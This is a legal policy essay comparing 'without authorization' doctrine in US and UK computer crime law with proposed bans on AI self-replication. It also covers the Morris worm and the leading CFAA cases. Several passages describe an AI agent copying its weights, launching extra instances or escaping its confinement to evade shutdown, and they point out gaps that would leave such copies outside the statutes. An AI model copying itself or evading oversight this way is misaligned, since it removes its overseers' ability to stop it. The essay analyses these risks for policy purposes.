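# Computer crime law's "without authorization" doctrine as a template for AI replication bans

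## The statutes and the AI replication clauses compared

Computer crime law covers interference with computers and the data on them. Its basic offense, entering a computer without permission, works like trespass on land. In the United States, the offense is in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), 18 U.S.C. § 1030, the first version of which Congress passed in 1984. In the United Kingdom, it is in the Computer Misuse Act 1990 (CMA). The CFAA describes entry with no permission at all as "without authorization", and American lawyers also use that phrase as a label for the large and contentious body of case law on what permission means.

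Since 2024, scientists, governments and campaigners have proposed rules with a similar structure for artificial intelligence. These rules, called replication clauses, forbid an AI system to copy itself without human approval. An AI model is stored as files containing its weights, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds. Anyone with the files and enough computing power can run the model. A system that could copy its own weights to another machine, or start more instances of itself, might therefore keep running after an attempt to switch it off. A group of academics and technologists gave that reason for a ban in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025).

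The computer crime statutes and the AI replication clauses both prohibit a routine act, such as logging in to a computer or launching another instance of a model, when it is done without permission. This lets lawmakers target only the bad cases without defining them by the harm they do. Most of the difficulty is then in deciding who can give permission, in what form, and how much it covers.

### The statutory texts

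The core CFAA offense, 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2), applies to anyone who "intentionally accesses a computer without authorization or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains" certain financial and credit records, information from a federal department or agency, or information from any "protected computer". The last category covers nearly everything in the other two, because a computer qualifies if its use affects interstate or foreign commerce or communication, and practically every machine on the internet meets that test. A prosecutor does not have to prove damage or profit. A first offense carries up to one year in prison, or up to five if the offender acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or tort, or obtained information worth more than $5,000.

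The offense has two limbs, and Congress defined only one, exceeding authorized access. A person must "access a computer with authorization" and then "use such access to obtain or alter information in the computer" which that person "is not entitled so to obtain or alter". Someone with a valid password can therefore commit the offense. The Supreme Court considered what makes a person "entitled" in *Van Buren v. United States* in 2021.

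Subsection (e) defines fourteen terms, including "computer", "damage", "loss" and "voting system", but it does not define "without authorization", "authorization" or "access". Its definition of exceeding authorized access uses both "authorization" and "access", so both forms of the offense depend on undefined terms.

Subsection (a)(5)(A) requires the damage, rather than the access, to be unauthorized. It covers a person who knowingly transmits a program or command and so "intentionally causes damage without authorization" to a protected computer. This is the part of the Act closest to self-spreading code. Subsections (a)(5)(B) and (C) cover damage that results from unauthorized access; (B) requires the intruder to have caused the damage recklessly, while (C) requires no particular mental state regarding the damage. The Secret Service and the FBI investigate violations. Under subsection (g),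 a private party who suffers damage or loss may also sue if the case involves one of five listed harms, such as losses of at least $5,000 within a year.

The CMA came six years after the first American statute. Under section 1, it is an offense to make a computer do something in order to gain access to programs or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorized. Unlike the CFAA, the CMA defines unauthorized access, and the definition depends on the consent of someone entitled to control that kind of access.

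### The replication clauses

The best-known replication clause comes from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. Participants met in Beijing in March 2024 and presented their proposals to senior Chinese officials on the second day, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. A "red line" here is a limit that no AI system or developer may cross. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) states that AI systems should not "be able to copy or improve" themselves unless they have "explicit human approval and assistance". The ban covers both exact copies and new AI systems of similar or greater ability.

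Read literally, the "and" in that condition requires a human both to approve the copy and to help make it. A system that asked for and received approval, then did all the work alone, would still violate the condition. The CFAA has no similar requirement. A customer whom a bank has authorized to log in can do so without the bank's help.

Two months later, ministers from 27 countries and a representative of the European Union adopted softer wording in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Paragraph 1.4 concerns "autonomous replication and adaptation conducted without explicit human approval or permission". It drops the requirement of assistance and replaces "and" with "or". The larger change is that the ministers only "recognize" that severe risks could come from a system's capability or propensity to evade human oversight.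 They list unapproved replication as one way of evading it. They did not forbid anything, but offered to gather more evidence and to work with developers on safeguards.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, returned to the language of prohibition. One example of a possible red line on its page, which the organizers have updated since the launch, is a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". The organizers credit this example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. They say that the campaign endorses no specific red line and that diplomats and scientists will have to settle the definitions.

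That sentence has two possible meanings, which lead to quite different laws. If "without explicit human authorization" modifies "replicating", the ban covers systems that could make an unapproved copy. If it modifies "development and deployment", the ban amounts to a licensing scheme, under which a developer may build a self-replicating system once somebody has authorized the project. The first meaning is more natural and fits the Beijing text, but a defendant's lawyer would still argue for the second.

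Some drafters omit any reference to permission. The World Economic Forum group, whose members include the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, wrote that AI systems "must not autonomously create copies of themselves", though they stressed that listing a line did not mean advocating it as regulation. The word "autonomously" replaces the "without approval" used in other clauses, but it limits the ban less clearly. The group held that a line on AI behavior applies even when the system is serving a human request, so a system that copied itself to finish a user's task would presumably be in breach, even though the user had started the process. The wording leaves open whether a copy made on an engineer's direct order counts as autonomous. Under the stricter *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), AI systems "must not be designed so that they can self-replicate", with no exception for approved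 cases. Hardin (2026), in *Statement of Shared Principles on AI*, described the coalition behind the declaration as a mix of faith groups, conservative media voices, labor unions, progressive organizations and AI specialists.

### Bills and treaty drafts

Several bills in the US Congress address replication without forbidding it. The Office of Rep. Sherman's *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* describes a research program at the National Institute of Standards and Technology to develop ways to monitor AI systems for self-replication, among other things, and to prevent it. Under S. 2938, a 2025 U.S. Senate bill, self-replication capabilities would be one subject of a report to Congress on test results.

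The bill most similar to the CFAA is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Lieu and Moran introduced on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would require the largest AI companies to keep the technical means to shut their systems down and to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days. One such incident is a "loss-of-control scenario", in which a system pursues, outside structured testing, a goal that its developer or operator did not intend. The bill's examples include a system "attaining without such authorization access to the model weights" that constitute it, where the authorization is that of the developer or operator.

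The clause covers access, so a system that reads its own weights without copying them would meet the description. Lieu and Moran used the CFAA's two central words and, like the Congress of the 1980s, defined neither, though they did say whose authorization counts. The consequences also differ from those of a crime. The incident triggers a report and perhaps a shutdown order, and the company faces civil penalties of up to $2 million a day for breaching its duties under the bill, or $20 million a day for violating the emergency-order provisions.

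Other proposals control AI without relying on permission to copy. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill that defines the forbidden system by what it can do and sets prison terms of up to 20 years. The summary has no replication clause. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders called the bill "forthcoming" on 3 September 2026 in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research nonprofit, has drafted a treaty of fifteen articles. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), it prohibits artificial superintelligence and sets thresholds on the computation used in training. The *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026) states that no organization should start fully automated recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves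 itself repeatedly, "without the means to monitor, and if needed, to halt such systems". An inspector could test for a working halt mechanism without having to establish who had given permission.

### What a system does and what it is able to do

Subsection (a)(2) of the CFAA punishes conduct, so a person who could break into a hospital's records but never tries has committed no offense. The Act's ban on trafficking in passwords comes closest to punishing a mere means of entry, but it requires the prosecutor to prove an intent to defraud. The World Economic Forum clause also covers conduct, since a system violates it only when it makes a copy.

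The Beijing clause differs in kind because it says "be able to". A model that has never copied itself still breaches the clause if it could do so without a human. Under the CFAA, permission makes an otherwise forbidden entry lawful, whereas in the Beijing clause it works more like an engineering specification. The developer must build or confine the system so that no copy can be made until a human has approved and helped. Approving a particular copy does not make the system compliant if it could have made that copy anyway.

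It is unclear whether "able" refers to a model's skill or to what it can do in its actual surroundings. Suppose a model has all the skill needed to copy its weights, but its developer keeps it on a machine with no outside connection and no route to the files. The developer is already in breach on the first reading, but on the second it complies until somebody changes the network settings. The Seoul ministers' phrase "capability or propensity" adds a system's tendency to replicate when it has the chance, which a laboratory would have to measure with a different kind of test. The Pro-Human wording depends on design, so a developer could dispute that the clause applies if its model gained the ability in training without anyone planning it.

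The proof required also differs, since an investigator needs a record of something that happened to show conduct, while a developer has to prove a negative to show that a system lacks a capability. IDAIS placed that burden on developers, who were to meet it through "rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs". American computer crime law offers little help with this, because a capability clause is almost entirely a rule about design, and subsection (g) of the CFAA bars civil suits under the Act for the negligent design of hardware or software.

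### Stored copies and running copies

"Copy" has two meanings for an AI system. A stored copy is a duplicate of the weights, which are files that do nothing until someone loads them. A running copy is another active instance of the system. An AI agent, meaning a model connected to tools that takes a series of actions towards a goal, can make one kind of copy without the other. It might start ten more instances of itself through its provider's ordinary interface without touching the weights, or move the weights to an outside server where nobody ever runs them.

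Running copies multiply what a system can do now, but the provider can stop them as long as they run on its machines. A stored copy outside the provider's control does no harm until someone runs it, but it may be impossible to recall. None of the clauses from Beijing, Seoul or the Global Call distinguishes running copies from stored ones. A strict reading of "copy itself" could require explicit human approval each time a cloud service adds an instance to meet demand, which software does automatically all day. A lenient reading could limit the phrase to weights, which would leave out the agent with its ten helpers.

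The AI Kill Switch Act shows that drafters can distinguish a running model from its stored weights. Its shutdown duties include the ability to "stop inference" (stop the model running), but a company that receives an emergency order must preserve the weights as evidence.

### The texts side by side

In the table, "not stated" means that the offense or clause itself has no words on the point.

| Text | Who must not act | Which act | Whose permission | What form | Mental state | Who enforces |
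|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA, (a)(2) | Any person | Accessing a computer and obtaining information | Not stated | Not stated | Intentional access | Federal investigators and prosecutors; injured parties in civil suits |
| CMA, section 1 | Any person | Causing a computer to perform a function in order to secure access | Someone entitled to control that kind of access | Consent | Intent to secure access; knowledge that it is unauthorized | Police and prosecutors |
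| IDAIS | AI systems; developers bear the burden of proof | Being able to copy or improve itself | A "human" | Explicit approval, plus assistance | Not stated | Domestic regulators, in outline |
| AI Seoul Summit | Nobody (names a risk) | Replicating and adapting autonomously | A "human" | Explicit approval or permission | Not stated | Nobody |
| World Economic Forum | AI systems | Creating copies autonomously | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
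| Global Call | Developers and deployers, by implication | Developing or deploying a system capable of replication | A "human" | Explicit authorization | Not stated | Treaty, national regulators and a verification body, as suggestions |
| *Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Designers, by implication | Designing a system that can self-replicate | No exception | No exception | Not stated | Not stated |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Nobody (the event triggers duties for large AI companies) | A system's gaining access to its own weights | Developer or operator | Not stated | Not stated for the company; the system's goal must be one that developer or operator did not intend | Department of Homeland Security |

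The largest gap in the replication clauses is the lack of any mental state requirement. Congress and Parliament both made intention part of the basic offense, so a person who enters the wrong system by mistake commits no crime. The gap matters more for replication than it would for computer crime, because a machine makes the copy and the person who might be held responsible may not have known about it at the time.

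Like most of the clauses, the CFAA does not specify whose permission counts. Its case law is worth consulting because judges had to settle that question themselves. Their task was easier, since a computer normally has an owner, who is the obvious person to ask. The word "human" does not identify any such person. It could mean the developer, a customer who rents access to the system, a hobbyist who has downloaded published weights, or a thief who has stolen them, and any of them could explicitly approve a copy.

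The Beijing, Seoul and Global Call texts demand more than the American statute only in requiring that approval be "explicit". This rules out an argument that CFAA defendants have often made, that permission was implied because the website was open to everyone. It does not specify how much a single approval can cover. Approval would be explicit whether an engineer approved one copy, approved a deployment of up to a thousand instances, or ticked a box once that let an agent "manage its own resources".

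## The Morris worm case and self-replicating code

One of the first leading cases under the CFAA concerned a program that copied itself. Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student in computer science at Cornell, released it onto the internet on 2 November 1988, and computers at universities, military sites and medical research centers crashed or stopped responding. A jury convicted him, and the Second Circuit upheld the conviction in *United States v. Morris* (1991).

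*The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) defines a worm as a program that can run independently and pass a fully working version of itself to other machines. About a decade before Morris released his worm in 1988, researchers at Xerox's PARC laboratory had built worms that moved between machines to do useful work. Morris sent his to computers whose owners had never agreed to run it.

### The copying rule

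Morris wanted to show how poor network security was by exploiting flaws he had discovered. His worm could enter a machine in four ways. It could use a bug in Sendmail, a program that transfers email, or in the finger daemon, which gives out limited information about a computer's users. It could also use the "trusted hosts" feature, which lets a user of one computer log in to another without a password, or it could guess passwords.

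Morris meant the worm to spread widely without attracting attention. Several copies on one machine would slow it down and reveal the worm, so the program first checked whether a machine already had a copy and installed one if the answer was "no". If the worm had skipped every machine that answered "yes", anyone could have protected a clean machine by programming it to answer "yes" falsely, so Morris had the worm copy itself anyway on every seventh "yes".

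An infected machine that received 70 queries an hour would therefore gain about ten surplus copies an hour. Morris relied on restarts to clear them, since shutting down a computer killed the worm and people typically did so every week or two. At one query a day, a machine would gain one surplus copy a week, and the next restart would remove it. At 70 queries an hour, it would gain about 1,680 in a week, far more than it could run. The copying rule is the same in both cases, but Morris underestimated how often the queries would come.

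The rate also rose as the worm spread, because every surplus copy sent out more queries. If each copy queried seven infected machines an hour, it would create one more copy an hour on average, and the total would double hourly. At that query rate, copying on every seventieth "yes" would have cut the growth to 10 percent an hour, but the total would still have doubled about every seven hours. For weekly restarts to keep up, the worm would have had to copy itself on fewer than about one "yes" in 1,200.

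The court's description simplifies the program. Seeley's *A Tour of the Worm*, based on a reconstruction of the source code, found that a new copy started running before it checked for other copies. One in seven skipped the check and ran indefinitely. Each of the rest tried to connect to a copy already on the machine, and a random draw decided which of the two would quit, though that copy kept guessing passwords for a while first. New copies also started without the existing lists of infected machines, so they kept attacking the machines they had come from. Spafford thought the one-in-seven rule was probably the main cause of the overloading, while Seeley treated it as one cause among several.

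Administrators' logs show how quickly the Morris worm attacked and overloaded computers. One physics department machine at the University of Chicago recorded more than 225 infection attempts from Cornell in seven and a half hours, according to Spafford. At the University of Utah, where Seeley worked, the main computer science machine became unusable 77 minutes after infection, when it reached its limit of 100 running processes. An administrator killed the worms 14 minutes later. Within another 21 minutes, reinfection had raised the average number of jobs waiting to run to 27, compared with the usual 0.5 to 2 for that time of night.

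The worm deleted no files except its own and altered none that it found. It disrupted machines because its copies used up their capacity. Orman (2003), in *The Morris Worm*, estimated that it affected at least one internet computer in 20, which would be about 3,000 of the 60,000 or so then connected. The cost of dealing with it ranged from $200 to more than $53,000 per site. When Morris saw what was happening, he and a friend at Harvard sent anonymous instructions for killing the worm, but the clogged network delayed the message until it was too late.

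A rule that required only "explicit human approval" would have done little to stop Morris, because he himself approved the copying and helped start it.

### Access without authorization

The prosecution relied on an offense that Congress had added in 1986. It applied to anyone who intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby damaged information or prevented authorized use, causing losses of at least $1,000 in a year. It did not apply to people who merely exceeded their authorization.

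Morris built his defense on that omission. He had permission to use computers at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley, all of them on the internet, and this permission also allowed him to send mail to other computers on the network and look up their users with the finger program. He argued that, at most, he had exceeded his authorization.

The Second Circuit answered that Morris had not used the two programs "in any way related to their intended function". Instead of sending mail or looking anybody up, he had found holes that let him into other people's computers. The judges accepted that the line between having no authorization and exceeding it might be unclear in some other case. The intended-function test comes from this part of the opinion.

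The judges also had a ground for finding Morris's access unauthorized that did not depend on the programs' intended function. He had designed the worm to reach computers where he had no account and no express or implied authority to release it, and to enter some of them by guessing passwords. Permission to use some federal interest computers did not protect him when he entered others. A Senate report had given the similar example of a Labor Department employee who uses the department's computers to break into one at the FBI.

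Morris also objected that the trial judge had not defined "authorization" for the jury. The appeals judges saw no need for a definition because the word was in common use and had no "technical or ambiguous meaning". The word has since caused a lot of litigation, which suggests its meaning was less clear than they thought.

### Intended function as a test

The test works best for the finger bug, because nobody had designed the finger program to run code sent by a user. The program set aside 512 bytes of memory for each request. The worm sent 536, and the extra 24 bytes overwrote part of the program's memory in a way that made the machine run Morris's code.

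Sendmail is a harder case. The worm used a debugging option that let testers send the program commands in place of an address, and many vendors and administrators had left the option switched on. Sendmail as a whole exists to deliver mail, so running a stranger's commands is outside its function. But the debugging option existed to run commands, even if its designers had only testers in mind. The court considered the program as a whole and did not discuss the option, so the opinion gives no guidance on whether a judge should look at the function of the whole program or of the option. It also doesn't settle whose intention counts when a program's author, its vendor and the administrator who installed it would each describe its purpose differently.

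The intended-function test is almost no help with the other two routes. The trusted hosts feature worked as designed, and so did the login program when the worm supplied a correct password. The entry was wrongful because the permission belonged to someone else. Only one of the worm's four routes is therefore a clear case under the test, and the conviction is easier to defend on the ground that Morris had no authority on the machines he reached.

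The test works less well for an AI agent that copies itself using tools it was given. Suppose a company gives an agent a cloud account and a tool for starting virtual machines, and the agent launches ten more instances of itself. The tool is meant for starting machines, so the access looks authorized even if nobody at the company wanted ten more agents. The same goes for an agent that moves its own weights with a file-transfer tool. A command line's function is to run commands, so almost anything an agent does with one would fall within that function.

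If the agent instead exploited a bug to escape from the machine that confined it, a court could treat this like Morris's use of the finger bug. The test separates breaking in from ordinary tool use, but drafters of replication clauses worry about unapproved copies made either way. A judge could extend the test to copies made with ordinary tools by describing a tool's function more narrowly, for example as "starting machines to serve the company's website". Any use that the company had failed to foresee might then become a federal crime.

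### Intent to enter and intent to damage

Morris also argued that the government had to prove he meant to stop other people from using their computers. The word "intentionally" appeared once in the 1986 offense, before "accesses", and Morris said that it applied to the damage as well.

Morris argued that the government had to prove he intended to cause damage, and he had some support. A House committee had called the offense a "malicious damage" felony, and the Senate report said it was for people who intentionally alter, damage or destroy data. The government pointed to a comma separating the access phrase from the damage phrase, but the judges did not find it decisive. They gave more weight to the 1984 version of the law, which had put "knowingly" before both the access and the damage. In 1986 Congress replaced both with a single "intentionally", next to the access. It made the change to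 protect people who access someone else's files by accident, a concern about access rather than damage. The government therefore had to prove only that Morris intended the unauthorized access, and his efforts to keep the worm from slowing machines down were no defense.

This holding puts the risk of a miscalculation on the person who deliberately enters without permission. That seems reasonable for self-copying code, because whoever releases it decides how it copies itself and may be unable to recall it afterwards. The objection is that the law then treats a student who miscalculated like a saboteur. The trial judge did not treat Morris that way, and sentenced him to three years of probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050, with no prison term.

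The holding applies only when the access itself is unauthorized. Someone with permission to use every machine involved could have misjudged the copying rate as badly as Morris did without committing an offense under the 1986 text. If an AI agent chose to make the copies, a prosecutor would also have to find a person who intended the access.

### Separate offenses for code and damage

In 1994, Congress rewrote the provision through the *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill*, which made it an offense to knowingly transmit a program, code or command with intent to damage a computer system or deny others its use. *Computer Crimes*, a law journal article, explains that the change removed the requirement of unauthorized access, so the law reached company insiders and network users who had arguably been immune because they had permission to access the system. The law also covered some reckless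 conduct.

Two years later Congress replaced this with the transmission offense now in § 1030(a)(5)(A), which already appears in Justia's *1997 US Code* (1997). The Congressional Research Service lists worms as an example of what subsection (a)(5) covers. The subsection's three offenses would apply differently to Morris's conduct.

| Offense | Must the access be unauthorized? | Mental state for the damage | Usual maximum for a first offense | Morris's conduct |
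|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a)(5)(A) | No, but the damage must be | Intentional | 10 years | Doubtful, since he tried to limit the load |
| (a)(5)(B) | Yes | Reckless | 5 years | Probably covered, since he knew that multiple copies could crash a machine |
| (a)(5)(C) | Yes | None, though the victim must also suffer a loss | 1 year | Covered |

Subsection (C) keeps the *Morris* holding on intent but reduces a first offense to a misdemeanor. The maximums for (A) and (B) apply only if the offense causes one of several listed harms; otherwise the limit is one year. An offender under (A) who knowingly or recklessly causes a death can be sentenced to life in prison.

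In 2008 Congress added another harm to the list, damage to ten or more protected computers within a year, according to the amendment notes in the U.S. Code. This suits a worm, which may do a little damage to each of many machines. But the threshold is based on the number of computers damaged, not the number of copies, so a thousand instances of an AI system that overwhelmed a single server would count as damage to only one computer.

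A damage offense fits replication better than an access offense in one respect, because it can reach people who were allowed to use the machine. Under the Ninth Circuit's *Intentional Damage to a Protected Computer*, a model jury instruction for 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(5)(A), the government does not have to prove that the defendant had no right to access the computer. An operator who used a valid cloud account to flood the provider with copies of an agent, intending to bring the service down, could be guilty. Permission is also simpler to judge, because people often let others use their computers on vague terms but seldom permit anyone to crash them. The UK has a comparable offense of unauthorized acts that impair a computer.

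Copying does not necessarily cause damage under the CFAA, which defines damage as impairment to the "integrity or availability" of data, a program, a system or information. Someone who copies a model's weights leaves the original intact and available, and a further instance running on spare rented capacity need not slow other users down. The definition does not mention loss of secrecy. A thief who breaks in and takes the weights can still be guilty of the access offense in subsection (a)(2), but an agent that uses valid credentials to copy its weights to a rented server may commit neither the access offense nor the damage offense. Supporters of replication clauses worry about this kind of copy, which could run unnoticed for months before it disrupted anything.

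Subsection (a)(5) also does not cover a close modern equivalent of Morris's mistake. Suppose an engineer who has permission to use a cloud service tells an agent to start as many helpers as it needs. The helpers start their own helpers, and the service goes down. (A) does not apply because the engineer did not intend the damage, and (B) and (C) do not apply because the access was authorized. Under the 1994 law, a prosecutor might have argued that the engineer was reckless, but since 1996 the reckless offense has required unauthorized access.

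## Four readings of "without authorization"

Morris had no account on the machines his worm attacked, so the Second Circuit could rely on the everyday meaning of "authorization". Many later defendants had a valid password or were visiting a public website, so judges had to decide what could end their permission. Courts and legal scholars have given four main answers. Under the contract-based reading, a person can lose permission by breaking written terms or a policy. Under the agency-based reading, an employee loses it by acting against the employer's interests. Under the code-based reading, access is unauthorized only when someone gets past a technical barrier, such as a password. Under the norms-based reading, authorization depends on what people generally consider acceptable, as it does when a stranger walks into a shop.

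Judges have applied these readings to both parts of the CFAA offense, accessing a computer without authorization and exceeding authorized access, and have not always distinguished between the two.

### Limits set by agreement or policy

In 2000 several former employees of EF, a student travel company, went to work for a new rival called Explorica. Explorica's vice president, Philip Gormley, wanted to undercut EF's prices, so he hired a consultancy, Zefer, to write a scraper, a program that collects data from a website automatically. The scraper sent more than 30,000 queries to EF's public website and collected 60,000 lines of prices. EF sued under subsection (a)(4) of the CFAA, which covers unauthorized access with intent to defraud, and won a preliminary injunction.

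The First Circuit upheld the injunction in *EF Cultural Travel BV v. Explorica, Inc* (Coffin, 2001) because of a confidentiality agreement that Gormley had signed while he worked for EF. It barred him from disclosing information if doing so "might reasonably be construed to be contrary to the interests of EF". There was evidence that he had told Zefer how the website was organized and what EF's tour codes meant. The codes appeared in the site's web addresses, and the court accepted that a patient visitor could in theory have worked them out by hand. But it held that Explorica, though free to browse the site even as a competitor, had probably exceeded its permission by using inside knowledge to build the scraper.

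Gormley's agreement therefore changed the legal status of visits to pages that anyone could open. A stranger who had signed nothing could have run the same scraper without breaking the law on this ground. Coffin did not decide whether using a scraper was enough by itself to make access unauthorized. The ruling was provisional, since EF had to show only that it was likely to win.

*United States v. Rodriguez* (2010) was a criminal case about a workplace policy. Roberto Rodriguez answered telephone inquiries for the Social Security Administration and could look up personal records in its databases. The agency allowed staff to do so only for business reasons. It announced this rule through training, notices, a daily on-screen banner and a form for staff to sign each year, according to Midpage's case summary, *United States v. Rodriguez* (2010). Rodriguez refused to sign the form from 2006 to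 2008. He asked a supervisor, "Why give the government rope to hang me?", according to the opinion as quoted in CYB3RCRIM3's *Prying by Former Bureaucrat* (2011).

Rodriguez looked up 17 people he knew, or their relatives, and continued after the agency told him that he was under criminal investigation. A court convicted him of 17 misdemeanors and sentenced him to 12 months in prison. The Eleventh Circuit upheld both. Fisher Phillips' *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* quotes the court's main reason, that agency policy authorized staff to obtain personal information only for business purposes. The government did not have to prove that he had profited from the information or used it in another crime. Rodriguez had made the case easier to decide by conceding at trial that he "did access things that were unauthorized".

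The best argument for the contract-based reading is that people ordinarily limit permission with words. Someone who lends a friend a car to drive to the airport does not have to install a device that prevents other trips. Technical controls would also have done little to stop Rodriguez. He needed access to many records because he could not know who would call next, and a password cannot block searches made out of curiosity while allowing those made for business. If written limits have no force, an employer in this position must either trust its staff completely or stop them from doing their jobs.

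*United States v. Drew* (2009) exposed the main weakness of the reading. Lori Drew of Missouri helped set up a profile on the social network MySpace for an invented 16-year-old boy. The profile was used to court and then reject Megan Meier, a 13-year-old who knew Drew's daughter. Megan then killed herself. MySpace's terms of service required truthful registration details, and federal prosecutors argued that breaking those terms made the access unauthorized. A jury convicted Drew of misdemeanors under subsection (a)(2) but acquitted her of the more serious versions of the charge.

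Judge George Wu threw out the convictions. He accepted that deliberately breaking a site's terms could, as a matter of language, make access unauthorized, but held that the offense would be unconstitutionally vague if that alone were enough. A criminal law must give people fair notice of what it forbids and give the authorities some standard for enforcing it. People expect a broken contract to lead to a civil claim, and nothing in the CFAA indicated that it could also lead to prosecution. The Act did not specify whether breaking any term would be enough or only certain ones. Website owners, who can rewrite their terms at will, would in effect be writing criminal law. Megan herself had broken MySpace's terms by being under the minimum age of 14.

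This objection is much stronger for website terms than for the rule in *Rodriguez*. Few visitors read terms of service, but Rodriguez saw a warning on his screen every working day and understood it well enough to refuse to sign the form. The fairness of the contract-based reading therefore depends heavily on how the owner communicates the limit. Better communication does not address Judge Wu's other concern, that this reading lets a private party decide what is a crime.

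### Permission lost through disloyalty

Unlike a written limit, the agency-based reading covers misuse that the owner did not foresee. In its leading case, a group of real estate companies had lent an employee, Jacob Citrin, a laptop for recording data on properties it might buy. According to the complaint, he decided to quit and go into business for himself, in breach of his contract. Before returning the laptop, he allegedly installed a secure-erasure program and used it to destroy the property data, of which the company had no other copy, and files that would have revealed his misconduct.

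Judge Posner (2006), in *International Airport Centers, L.L.C. v. Citrin*, held for the Seventh Circuit that Citrin's permission to use the laptop ended when he "resolved to destroy" the files. Posner relied on agency law, which governs people who act on behalf of others. Unless the parties agree otherwise, an agent's authority ends if he secretly acquires interests opposed to his principal's or commits a serious breach of loyalty. Citrin's right to use the laptop rested only on his job, so it ended when his disloyalty ended his authority as an agent. The decision reinstated the company's lawsuit but did not decide whether the company's allegations were true.

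Posner acknowledged that "exceeding authorized access" might seem to describe Citrin's conduct better than "without authorization". He called the difference between the two "paper thin" but "not quite invisible". His example of exceeding authorization was Explorica, which had permission to use a public website but went too far.

The strongest argument for this reading is that an employer cannot withdraw permission over a plan it does not know about. If permission lasts until the employer revokes it, a disloyal employee stays authorized for as long as the plan stays hidden. Posner also noted that Congress meant the Act to cover disgruntled programmers who destroy an employer's data as they leave, as well as outsiders who write viruses and worms.

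The Ninth Circuit rejected his approach three years later. Christopher Brekka managed several aspects of a Nevada addiction treatment center for a company called LVRC. While negotiating to buy a share of LVRC, he emailed its documents to himself and his wife, including a financial statement, the marketing budget and a report naming past and current patients. The talks failed and he left. LVRC had no written employment agreement with him and no guidelines against emailing documents to a personal computer, so it argued that he had acted without authorization because he took the documents for his own purposes.

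In *LVRC Holdings LLC v. Brekka*, Judge Ikuta (2009) concluded that a person acts without authorization only if he never had permission to use the computer for any purpose, or if the employer has withdrawn permission and he uses the computer anyway. She relied on a dictionary definition of authorization, "permission or power granted by an authority". LVRC had given Brekka permission to use its computers and had not withdrawn it, so he was authorized. She found nothing in the CFAA to suggest that permission ends when an employee decides to act against the employer's interests. The statute's separate definition of exceeding authorized access implied the opposite, because it assumed that someone could break an employer's limits and still be authorized to use the computer.

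Ikuta's main objection to *Citrin* was that employees would lack notice, since someone whose access was still in place would have no reason to know that disloyal use was a federal offense. Under *Citrin*'s reasoning, Brekka would have become a criminal "once his mental state changed from loyal employee to disloyal competitor", even if he was opening the same files as the day before. LVRC was suing for money, but the same statutory words also define a crime, and American courts resolve doubts about criminal statutes in the defendant's favor, a principle called the rule of lenity.

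The agency-based reading also makes a federal crime depend on rules of loyalty that may differ between states. The Federal Bar Association (2011) suggested that the CFAA's interstate reach arguably favors a single federal common law over "state law issued from 50 state capitals". A federal common law would make the rule uniform, but judges would still have to decide how much disloyalty ends permission.

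Authorization in *Brekka* depended on whether the employer had given or ended permission, so the decision was not code-based. Brekka's login to LVRC's website statistics still worked 14 months after he left, when an administrator noticed someone using it. Both sides accepted that any login by Brekka after he left would have been without authorization, even though no technical barrier stopped him. A working password therefore did not prove that he still had permission. He won that part of the case because LVRC could not show that he was the user.

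### Technical barriers

The law professor Orin Kerr set out the standard form of the code-based reading in *Cybercrime's Scope* (2003). He argued that courts should treat access as unauthorized only when a user gets around a restriction built into the computer's code. A user can do this by posing as someone with greater privileges, for example with a stolen password, or by exploiting a flaw that makes a program behave in a way its designers did not intend. The worm's password guessing is an example of the first method, and its attack on the finger program is an example of the second. Breaking a contract would give the owner only a civil claim.

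The main advantage is clarity. Anyone who meets a password prompt knows that the owner wants to keep strangers out, and would know they were ignoring the owner's wishes if they guessed the password. The owner can still write any terms, but has to build a barrier before the criminal law will help enforce them.

The best-known judicial support came in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), or *Nosal I*. David Nosal had left Korn/Ferry, an executive search firm, and persuaded former colleagues to help him start a competitor. They used their own logins to take names and contact details from the firm's confidential database. The firm allowed them to see the data but not to disclose it, and prosecutors charged Nosal with helping them exceed their authorized access. A trial judge dismissed those charges, and an enlarged Ninth Circuit panel agreed. Mondaq's *Ninth Circuit En Banc Decision Creates Circuit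 Split With First Circuit* explains that the court limited "exceeds authorized access" to people who are allowed to open some files but open others that are off limits. A broader reading would have turned a law against hacking into one against misusing information.

Chief Judge Alex Kozinski, who wrote the opinion, was concerned about people far less culpable than Nosal. Employers often reserve work computers for business, and employees often use them to chat with friends, shop or play games. If breaking such a policy exceeded authorized access under subsection (a)(4), it would also do so under subsection (a)(2), which requires no fraud. An employee who did a sudoku on a work computer could be a federal criminal. So could someone who falsely described himself as tall and handsome on a dating site whose terms banned misleading information. The government replied that it would not prosecute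 trivial violations. Kozinski thought that people should not have to depend on a prosecutor's restraint, and he cited *Drew* as a sign of how far prosecutors might go.

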